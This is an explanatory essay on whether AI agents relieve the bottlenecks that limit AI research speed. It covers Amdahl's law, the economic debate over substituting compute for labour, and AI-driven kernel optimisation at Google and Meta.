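# Whether AI assistance also relieves the bottlenecks that limit research speedup

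## How slow steps limit research speedup, and what could relieve them

AI research is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. Over the past two years, the companies that do most of it have given a growing share of the work to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, running code and reading the results themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of its newly merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

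Faster coding may not speed up research as a whole by the same amount, because a new idea also needs someone to check the code, chips to run the test on, and a judgment about the result. If those steps take as long as before, writing code faster mostly gets it to the next queue sooner. A bottleneck is a step or input that limits the speed of the whole process when the others get faster, and relief is any change that makes a bottleneck less limiting. The dispute is over whether AI also relieves the bottlenecks or only speeds up the work around them.

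Experts disagree widely on this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by an international group of researchers. It cites a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that as much AI progress as occurred from 2018 to 2024 could soon happen in two years. That estimate applies only to scenarios in which AI systems already outdo human researchers on month-long projects.

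### One cycle of research

In an invented but ordinary case, a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same texts if it saw the easy ones first. She picks this idea over a dozen others on her list. She, or these days an AI agent, writes code to reorder the texts and a test to check whether that helped. A colleague reads the code before it is added to the shared codebase, where a mistake can spoil other people's work. The job then waits until enough chips are free, and runs for hours or days. If it crashes or the numbers look odd, somebody has to find out whether the fault lies in the idea, the code or the machines. If it finishes, somebody has to decide whether a small gain is real or noise, and whether it would hold in a much larger model, before she picks the next idea to test.

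Real laboratories divide the work more finely. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, borrows the method of the American jobs database O\*NET to break AI research into more than sixty tasks, grouped in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) follows an improvement further, to the point where researchers put the winning ideas into a core training run. OpenAI adds that a failure at any part of the process can hold up the entire loop.

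That last stage uses chips differently from the earlier ones. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, while training compute is used for a model's main training run. People who say that "compute" limits AI progress may mean that researchers can't test enough ideas or that the final run can't be any bigger, and a method that lets small tests use less compute helps only with the first problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists long training runs among the things that could limit the pace even with a fully automated workforce. Developers can move chips from one use to another. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the chips it allotted to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, and an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

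### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave the standard account of how a slow step limits an otherwise fast process. The blogger evnm illustrates it in *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping vegetables and then 45 minutes of roasting. Pre-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, a fifteenfold speedup, but the total time falls only 23%, from 60 minutes to 46. Even faster chopping can't bring it below 45.

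For a process with several steps, one after the other, the rule is

S = 1 / Σ(f_i / s_i)

Here f_i is the share of the original time that step i took, s_i is how many times faster that step has become, and S is the overall speedup. The shares add up to 1, and a step that hasn't changed has s_i = 1. If a single step with share f gets faster and faster while the other steps stay the same, S approaches 1 / (1 − f) but never exceeds it.

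As an example with invented numbers, suppose one research cycle takes 100 hours. Coding takes 40 of those hours, review 15, waiting for experiments 30 (queue and run time together), and deciding what to do next 15.

| Step | Hours before | Coding 10x faster | All four steps faster | Coding and review instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Review | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Waiting for experiments | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
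| Deciding | 15 | 15 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 41.5 | 45 |
| Overall speedup | 1x | 1.56x | 2.4x | 2.2x |

Making coding ten times faster makes the whole cycle only 1.56 times faster. If review also becomes 3 times faster, waiting 1.5 times and deciding 1.2 times, the whole cycle becomes 2.4 times faster. Making coding and review instantaneous but leaving the other steps unchanged would make it 2.2 times faster. Once coding is fast, small gains in the steps that are harder to speed up can save a lot of time. After the tenfold gain, doubling coding speed again saves 2 hours per cycle, while halving the wait saves 15.

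The shares have to be measured in elapsed time, which includes time spent waiting for jobs to run. A survey of how researchers spend their working day would show almost no waiting, because people do something else while a job runs.

AI assistance can also make a step slower. evnm points out that language models write bugs quickly as well as code, which can mean more iterations of the loop. If faster coding doubled the review hours in the example, the speedup would fall from 1.56x to 1.27x. Something similar may happen in practice, since Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck as its staff pushed more code.

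### Why people draw opposite conclusions from the same arithmetic

Hardly anyone disputes the formula, but people who expect a large speedup say the 1.56x is too pessimistic because it assumes that only one step gets faster. An agent that writes code can also read code, investigate a crashed run and propose the next test. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper about AI in chip design, assumes that writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. Making that step 20 times faster then gives an overall speedup of 1.235x, and making it instant gives 1.25x. But the paper warns that the accelerated share changes once agents also speed up specification, debugging or verification. It says the equation "argues against a faulty extrapolation, not against broad AI productivity gains".

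Anthropic also argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most of the progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, people who spend most of their time on direction can each steer far more of this work than before.

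Sceptics answer that the steps that have sped up are the easy ones, and that waiting and deciding will be harder to speed up. On waiting, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says that one of the strongest objections to runaway progress through software alone is based on the need for compute-heavy experiments. On deciding, they can point to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to work on the questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results. OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort as automation increases, and thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

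*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the sceptical view of deciding in the same form as Amdahl's law. It assumes that any number of agents can share the routine parts of a task, but that a fraction ν of the task is new and needs human judgment, one decision after another. The speedup then can't exceed 1/ν. If ν is 15%, the share taken by deciding in the invented example, the limit is about 6.7x however many agents take part. The paper states that its simulations illustrate the model but don't prove it. The limit depends on the assumption that judgment stays human and serial, which the optimists doubt.

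The disagreement is therefore about how much faster waiting and deciding, the last two rows of the table, can get. Suppose, as before, that coding is 10 times faster and review 3 times. For the whole cycle to go 5 times faster, waiting and deciding together would have to fall from 45 hours to 11, roughly a fourfold speedup. For a tenfold gain, they would have to fall to one hour. Modest relief is enough to beat the pessimistic figure, but the whole cycle would still speed up far less than coding does.

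### Three kinds of relief

The most direct way to relieve a bottleneck is to speed up the slow step. For example, improving a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication) can make the same calculation run faster on the same chips, so the experiment finishes sooner. In the formula, this increases s_i.

Another way to relieve a slow step is to need less of it. A researcher might test an idea on a small model before committing to a large run, or catch a fault early enough to avoid restarting the run. Better choices can also reduce the number of cycles needed for a useful result, which the formula for a single cycle treats as fixed. Suppose a result used to take ten cycles and now takes eight, because the researcher drops weak ideas sooner. In the invented example, that raises the speedup from the 1.56x due to faster coding to 1.95x, without making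 any step faster still. This is one reason research judgment (skill at choosing problems, picking experiments and knowing which results to trust) could matter more than the 15% of time spent on deciding would suggest.

The remaining option is to replace the step with something else. An automated reviewer can read a change that a colleague would have read, and a careful analysis of old results can sometimes settle a question that would otherwise need a new run. The replacement takes its own time and makes its own errors. If the automated reviewer misses a bug, a run may fail later, and the lost time would be counted as waiting, so it would not be included in a measurement of review time.

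Relieving one bottleneck can worsen another. An agent that tries twenty variants of an idea saves the researcher some hard thinking about which one to test, but it uses more compute for experiments. This helps only where compute is less scarce than the researcher's thinking time. In a laboratory already short of chips, it worsens the more serious bottleneck.

### Latency and throughput

"Faster experiments" can mean lower latency, the time from starting an experiment to having its result, or higher throughput, the number of experiments finished in a given period.

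Suppose an experiment occupies 64 chips for three days. If the laboratory buys another 64 chips and runs a second experiment alongside it, throughput doubles from one result every three days to two, but latency stays the same because each result still takes three days. The extra chips are as good as a speedup for a list of unrelated ideas, but they help little with a chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before. The length of the longest such chain is the serial depth. Spreading one experiment over all 128 chips might produce its result in a day and a half if the calculation divides well, which would improve both latency and throughput.

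Amdahl's law, in the form above, is about latency, the time it takes to finish a fixed piece of work. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems rather than finish the same problem sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies this to agents, and suggests that people use them to get through a larger number of routine problems in the same time. On that view, a laboratory with tenfold faster coding should expect to try many more ideas per month, rather than get results from each idea ten times sooner, as long as it has the chips to run them and people or agents who can make sense of the results.

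Anthropic says that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how fast experiments run, how many can run at once and how soon results arrive. Of the three, only the number running at once is purely a matter of throughput, and it is the easiest to increase by spending money.

### From one step to the whole

Most published figures on AI and research speed measure a single step, because that is what companies can count. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In March 2026, it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced around 4 times as much with AI as they would have without it. The company thinks the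 real figure was somewhat lower. Even if the estimate were correct, it would describe people's output, and the models would not necessarily improve 4 times faster.

The same agents do much better at some research steps than at others. OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models. These success rates don't measure speedup, which also depends on how long each task used to take and whether other work was waiting for it.

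Tests run outside the companies have the same problem. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that most benchmarks of AI research lack a human baseline or have one for only 8 or 40 hours of work, and that the tasks in them often don't resemble frontier research. An agent could plausibly do well on textbook problems and still fail to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimized heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names two difficulties that such tests leave out: managing ambiguous goals and waiting a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm made the model better.

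Saving working hours also doesn't translate directly into faster research. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), some participants' descriptions of their work suggested that agents able to pass certain engineering tests might automate half of researchers' hours. One participant stressed that the overall effect could be much greater or much smaller than such estimates imply. It would be smaller if researchers had been doing the automated work while they waited for a run to finish, because that work wasn't delaying anything. It could be greater if researchers spent the freed hours on the slowest step.

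## Can AI labour replace experiment compute? The dispute between Forethought and Epoch AI

A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no more chips than today would have far more ideas than it could test. Its speed would depend on how well thinking can replace computing, such as when a better-designed test or a closer reading of old results makes a bigger run unnecessary. In 2025, researchers debated this using a formula from economics. They focused on the software intelligence explosion, an extreme case in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. But the number they disagreed about, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute, also determines how much an ordinary laboratory gains when its agents do ten times as much work on the same chips.

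### Epoch AI's objection

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* raised the compute objection in early 2025, as part of a wider argument that AI will earn most of its value outside research. Earlier work at Epoch AI had found a software explosion about as likely as not, assuming that research needs only researchers' effort. The article rejects that assumption because research also needs data from experiments. If effort and experiments are complements, so that more of one is of limited use without more of the other, the supply of chips soon limits what extra effort can achieve. AI could help make more chips, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably well beyond, and the explosion would then no longer depend on software alone.

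The evidence for complementarity was indirect. Among the software fields that Epoch AI had studied, AI had the fastest growth in both experiment compute and software efficiency, each around 3 to 4 times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but extra labour might still have replaced some of them. Programmers have also automated a great deal of research work, with software libraries and lately with language models, and no explosion followed. The article's only number for complementarity came from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (a measure of how easily one can replace the other) is about 0.7. Epoch AI considered this low enough to stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

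Epoch AI conceded that all of this evidence was low-quality and that AI research might be an unusual case. It concluded that, without better data, people should treat a software-only explosion as unlikely.

### The formula and its ceilings

Tom Davidson answered for Forethought that April, in a note that he described as rough. He first put the objection into a form that readers could check, using the constant-elasticity formula with which economists predict output from labour and capital:

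Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is the amount of compute, and L is the amount of cognitive labour from people or AI. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters. If K and L are equal, a 1% increase in compute raises the pace by α percent. Davidson sets α at 0.5. ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and the lower ρ is, the more each depends on the other.

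Suppose K and L both equal 1 today, which makes Y equal 1 as well. Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero (at ρ = −1, for example, it is simply 1/L). The labour term disappears, leaving

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so progress could never exceed 32 times today's pace, however many AI researchers the laboratory ran. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = K^α L^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. There is then no ceiling, and with α = 0.5 the pace grows with the square root of labour.

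Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how far buyers shift from one input to another when prices change. The ceiling exists when σ is below 1 (the inputs are complements) but not when it is above 1 (they are substitutes). The ceilings in the table below come from Forethought's note or follow from its formula. The three columns before them apply the formula to finite amounts of labour.

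| ρ | σ | Pace with 100x labour | With 1,000x | With 100,000x | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.5x | about 6x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0x | 10x | 20x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7x | 18x | 66x | about 1,000x |
| 0 | 1 | 10x | 32x | 316x | none |

The ceiling on research speed varies enormously with ρ, but the pace at 100 times today's labour varies much less, from 3.9x at ρ = −0.4 to 10x at ρ = 0. The value of ρ therefore matters less for predicting how agents will affect research speed over the next few years than for assessing the risk of an intelligence explosion.

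Epoch AI's figure of 0.7 came from a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval. The figure means roughly that when wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machinery, manufacturers end up with 7% more machinery per worker. Converted exactly, it gives ρ = −0.43 and a ceiling of 5x. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4, which gives his ceiling of 6x. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper about labour markets in developing economies, cites a later range of 0.5 to 0.7 from the same two economists, which would put the ceiling between 2x and 5x. It adds that they were measuring traditional capital, not AI.

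Davidson's ceiling also differs slightly from Epoch AI's claim. The ceiling limits the pace of progress, while Epoch AI wrote about the total gain in efficiency before an acceleration fizzles out. A laboratory running at a steady 5x could still make large efficiency gains in a few years. Getting from the ceiling to Epoch AI's claim requires the further assumption that ideas become harder to find, so that the pace falls again once the easy ones are gone. Davidson says he isn't sure how Epoch AI arrived at its figure and that this is his attempt to reconstruct it.

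### Davidson's replies

Davidson objects that the manufacturing figure comes from far too narrow a range. Economists typically estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands or more. He calls the extrapolation "truly heroic" and says that, as far as he knows, economists like this formula more for its convenient mathematics than for its fit to data. Estimates over longer periods also give higher values of ρ, according to Forethought's note. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that this may be because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

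This is a good reason to distrust 0.7, but it doesn't supply a better number. Nobody has measured the elasticity, so it could be lower or higher. The point about quick reorganisation also assumes part of what is in dispute. New ways of doing research have to be tested too, and the two sides disagree about how much testing research can do without.

A commenter in the online discussion of Forethought's note offered better evidence, drawn from AI's own history. In the thirteen years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold, while labour grew perhaps a thousand- or ten-thousand-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a hard bottleneck long ago, extra chips should have been nearly worthless, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their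 budgets on compute as it got cheaper. The commenter thought these predictions were plainly false. Davidson accepted the argument against the simple formula and said it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2. He found it less powerful against a version of the formula that counts only near-frontier experiments, those comparable in size to the largest training runs, because their number has not grown nearly as much.

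He next replies that factory data describe the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo had asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, and the sixfold gain is measured against a company with only median researchers, which is weaker than any real laboratory because real laboratories already employ their best people.

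The reply's theoretical argument is stronger than its numerical evidence. A researcher who does more of the same work adds to L, which doesn't change the ceiling. But learning twice as much from each run in effect doubles K, and the ceiling doubles with it because the two are proportional. So the formula allows labour to raise the ceiling if better thinking helps a laboratory learn more from its experiments, and doesn't only produce more ideas to test. Factory data can't show how often that happens in AI research.

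In Forethought's note, Davidson also questions the shape of the formula. When ρ is negative, progress depends on the weakest link, because one stalled input eventually holds up all progress. Davidson suggests that AI research may instead depend on its strongest link, so that only one route to progress has to avoid the compute bottleneck. Researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, improve the scaffolding (the software around a finished model that lets it use tools and work in steps), or have AI produce better training data.

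Scaffolding can improve a model without a new training run, but that isn't enough if the improvements run out after a year. Small experiments also miss some improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that does little for small models but much more for large ones.

One of Davidson's more important arguments, by his own ranking, is that the ceilings on speedup are too low to believe. He finds a maximum below 10x implausible, which would rule out values of ρ below about −0.3, and is somewhat doubtful of anything below 30x. That would exclude nearly every estimate from the wider economy. He reached this view by considering, and discussing with AI researchers, what a laboratory could do with abundant labour: stop hopeless experiments early, optimise every part of its software, and run smaller experiments,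 an option with no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports separate interviews in which AI researchers guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, though they stressed how uncertain they were. Much of that range lies below Davidson's threshold. But the researchers were picturing a large amount of labour, not an infinite one, and the table gives paces between 2x and 18x at a thousand times today's labour for every negative value of ρ. The interviews therefore can't be used to tell whether the ceiling is 6x or 1,000x.

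The same commenter makes a stronger case for high ceilings with a thought experiment. Imagine a company with all of OpenAI's resources, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. It would probably progress far more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps ten times more slowly. If moving up from the aliens to today's researchers brings such a large gain, it would be odd for the gains to stop at today's level. Davidson thought this was probably the best argument against even the version that counts near-frontier experiments. But he thought a sceptic could reply that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more, which suggests that compute has already become scarce. The sceptic would then have to accept what Davidson calls a weird coincidence, that labour helps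 a lot up to the present level and not much beyond it.

### Davidson's own estimate

Davidson concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value hardly matters in the early stages of an explosion, while total labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. This slightly understates the effect of ρ, since the table shows a threefold difference at 1,000 times, 10x against 32x. At 100,000 times, the difference is sixteenfold. Compute could therefore stop an explosion in its later stages even if it doesn't prevent one from starting.

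Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10–40%. He set a high threshold for such an explosion, requiring software improvements worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within one year and without more hardware. He wrote that it was hard to know whether he disagreed with Epoch AI's overall conclusion, but they do disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Epoch AI treats AI research like the rest of the economy unless there is a reason not to, and Davidson thinks he has several such reasons.

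### An estimate from four AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI research. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Their model of progress is

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms and F is its research effort, which depends on compute and labour through the same constant-elasticity formula as before. The exponent φ shows whether past progress makes new progress easier or harder, λ allows for duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a scaling factor. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits F, so adding AI labour can't sustain an explosion. Only a φ above 1 could, and in that case human researchers alone would already be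 enough to cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition is the much easier φ + λ > 1.

To estimate σ, they assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and research compute for the progress they want. Chips have become far cheaper relative to researchers, and the size of the companies' response shows how replaceable the two are:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

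H is the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of a unit of compute. The estimated slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. For each 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. At that value, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so limited compute doesn't cap how much AI labour can speed up research.

Whitfill and Wu then used the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but with a standard error of 0.18, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the ceiling is 1x, meaning that extra labour can't speed up research without more large experiments.

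The answer reverses because the two measures of compute have opposite price trends. A unit of compute got much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace it. Which measure someone finds more relevant depends on whether they think progress needs experiments near the size of the largest models, or that results from much smaller experiments also apply to larger ones.

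The data are too weak to settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they set it at one third of training compute throughout, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though the model is supposed to measure the effect of that number. The near-frontier version also controls for training compute. Since research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, it can't vary independently, and the estimate near zero reflects only how headcount moved with wages and chip prices.

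Other inputs were also uncertain. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, which is below 1 and corresponds to a ceiling of roughly 300x with α = 0.5, although they describe their alternative results as qualitatively similar. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero or below it in all their checks.

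The study also treats all labour as alike and assumes that AI did none of the research before 2025. It is more relevant than a study of factories, but it provides no evidence about Davidson's smarter and faster workers.

### A proposed experiment and a 2026 estimate

Whitfill later argued that this kind of statistical work could reveal little more. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software innovation each achieves. Randomizing the budgets would ensure that the result didn't simply reflect successful teams receiving more compute. They also suggested testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones.

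Randomising compute budgets would mainly measure α, the value of extra compute at today's staffing. To find ρ, a laboratory would also have to vary labour and see whether extra chips become more valuable to teams with many more agents. Varying labour is easier than it used to be, because a company can assign a thousand agents to a team for a month, which it couldn't do with a thousand people. Ho and Whitfill themselves raise a harder problem, which is that checking whether an innovation works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run. Very few organisations have that much, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would settle the whole question.

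Ho and Whitfill also challenge Davidson's claim that without a hard ceiling, at ρ = 0, the returns to software research look comfortably high enough for an explosion. They define those returns as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double once. Above 1, progress keeps accelerating. Their central estimates exceed 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though with wide uncertainty. But the estimates assume that all research inputs grow together. If labour grows while compute stays fixed, only labour's share of the returns counts, even at ρ = 0. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, based on a guess at how laboratories divide their research spending and an assumption of competitive markets. That leaves a third of the returns, which brings all the estimates below 1.

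Davidson treats α as the less important parameter, but raising it from a half to the same two thirds would lower the ceiling from 32x to 7.6x at ρ = −0.2, and from about 6x to 2.8x at ρ = −0.4. The lower end of his preferred range for ρ would then imply a maximum speed he considers implausible.

Work from 2026 has not settled the value of σ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list experiment compute as a possible bottleneck if it strongly complements AI capabilities. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes his value for σ (0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83) from earlier models, mainly one by Epoch AI. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability.

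A σ of 0.61 doesn't imply a very low ceiling in Tadepalli's formula, which combines human researchers with AI researchers and uses "compute" to mean the chips that run the AI researchers. The limit set by the remaining human work rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. At σ = 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises that limit almost sixfold. In these simulations, a slow fall in the cost of running AI researchers is the more likely obstacle, and learning σ exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out the compute that researchers need for their experiments, so his 49% doesn't answer Epoch AI's objection.

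## Faster kernels: AlphaEvolve at Google and Anthropic's training-code test

A laboratory can run more experiments on the chips it already owns by making its code more efficient. This is the most direct way for labour to replace compute, and its effect is much easier to measure than the elasticity of substitution, because engineers can time the code before and after a change. Google and Meta now give part of this work to AI agents and use the results in production.

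### What a kernel does

AI chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from main memory, so a badly written kernel (the program for one operation) leaves the arithmetic units idle while data arrives.

A typical kernel multiplies two matrices, which are grids of numbers. For grids with n rows and n columns, this takes about 2n³ additions and multiplications. A naive kernel reads 2n³ numbers from main memory, because it fetches both numbers for every multiplication. A better one copies a square tile of each grid, b numbers wide, into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units and reuses it. That cuts the reading to 2n³/b numbers, so a kernel with tiles 100 numbers wide reads a hundredth as much. The tiles have to fit in the fast memory, and their best size also depends on the shapes of the grids, the chip, and the operations that come before and after.

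For a given calculation, the hardware sets a minimum time:

T ≥ max(W / P, Q / B)

W is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the chip's peak rate, Q is the amount of data that must move to and from main memory, and B is the speed of that memory. Engineers call this limit the roofline. A kernel is compute-bound if W/P is the larger term and memory-bound if Q/B is larger. Rewriting a kernel can't make it faster than this limit unless the rewrite changes the calculation itself.

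### AlphaEvolve's search

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that improves programs by trial and error. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores each version. The system then picks a program from its store of earlier attempts, gives it to Google's Gemini models along with other attempts and their scores, and prompts them for an edit. It runs, scores and stores the edited program, then repeats the process. Tests that take little computing come first, so that faulty programs are dropped before the more demanding ones. Because the search needs thousands of model outputs, rather than the millions its predecessor FunSearch needed, it is practical to use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

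For Gemini, the team used the search to improve the rule that chooses tile sizes in an important matrix-multiplication kernel. Each candidate rule was scored by the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The search could change only the tile sizes, not the arithmetic, so every version would still give correct results. The team collected the shapes of real matrices from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of them and tested whether the rule also worked on the other half. The best rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had designed. It also reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, and Google put it into production.

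### Why a 23% faster kernel saves 1%

If the kernel takes up a fraction f of training time and now runs 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

f(1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

The bracket equals 0.187, which makes f about 5.3%. Because the 1% is rounded, the share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would save only about 5% of training time, so larger savings require improvements to many kernels. If the kernels that make up 60% of training time all became 1.23 times as fast, training time would fall by 11%.

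All of these figures come from Google. Google DeepMind (2025) repeated the 23% and 1% figures in its announcement, and Google Cloud later did the same. According to the paper, AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments, but the announcement puts the engineering time at weeks.

### Shorter experiments, or room for more

A faster training kernel shortens every run that uses it. If it cut training time by 1%, a 100-day run would finish a day earlier. In the hypothetical research cycle with 30 hours of waiting for experiments, the same 1% cut would save at most 18 minutes.

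AlphaEvolve's scheduling result lets Google run more jobs at once, but each job takes as long as before. Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns jobs to machines, and a machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are partly free. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take each job, so that fewer resources go unused. The team tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across all of Google's data centres. Later measurements confirmed that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The formula balances ordinary processors and memory across the whole company, so this doesn't imply 0.7% more AI chips for research.

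AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32% and the code around it by 15%. Attention is how a language model relates the words in a text to one another. The kernel belonged to a model that Google uses for inference (running finished models) on graphics processors (GPUs). A gain like this would shorten only experiments in which models generate a lot of output, such as tests of a finished model or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. AlphaEvolve's simplification of an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU added little, because Google's design tools independently found the same one.

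The saving in engineers' time may matter more to researchers than the 1% cut in Gemini's training time. Before AlphaEvolve, engineers could search automatically for good tile sizes, but Novikov and colleagues note that this interrupts research because every change in matrix shape requires a new search. The rule AlphaEvolve found also works on shapes that weren't used in finding it, so a researcher who changes a model's dimensions can start the run straight away.

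### Results at Meta and OpenAI

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that similarly searches through hundreds of versions of a kernel and does in hours what takes experts weeks. Meta needs thousands of kernels because nearly every combination of chip, model design and operation requires its own. *KernelEvolve* (2025), the technical paper on the same system, adds that Nvidia's, AMD's and Meta's own chips differ too much for engineers to move a kernel directly between them.

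| What the agent improved | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Google: kernel for training Gemini | Rule designed by Google's experts | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% |
| Google: attention kernel for inference | Code already optimised by a compiler | Kernel 32% faster |
| Meta: inference for an advertising model on Nvidia GPUs | Automatic optimisation with torch.compile, plus chip makers' libraries | Over 60% more throughput |
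| Meta: training of an advertising model on Meta's own chips | Not stated | Over 25% more throughput |

A 25% gain in training throughput reduces training time by 20%, which would save six of the 30 hours of waiting in the invented cycle. Meta's results are probably so much larger than Google's because Meta's old code had more room for improvement. Google's experts had already tuned the Gemini kernel, while Meta's advertising models use many unusual operations that chip makers' libraries don't cover. Without a dedicated kernel, these operations run on slow general-purpose code or on an ordinary processor. Public language models weren't trained on data about Meta's own chips, so KernelEvolve looks up the chip's manuals while it works. A laboratory that trains fairly standard language models on well-known chips should expect gains closer to Google's.

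The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. According to BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Arrives*, a second-hand account, OpenAI rebuilt the software that runs its models with help from GPT-5.5, and text generation became more than 20% faster. The rebuild included a new way of distributing work between machines, so only part of that gain may come from faster kernels. The gain also applies to running finished models rather than training them.

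### Anthropic's training-code test

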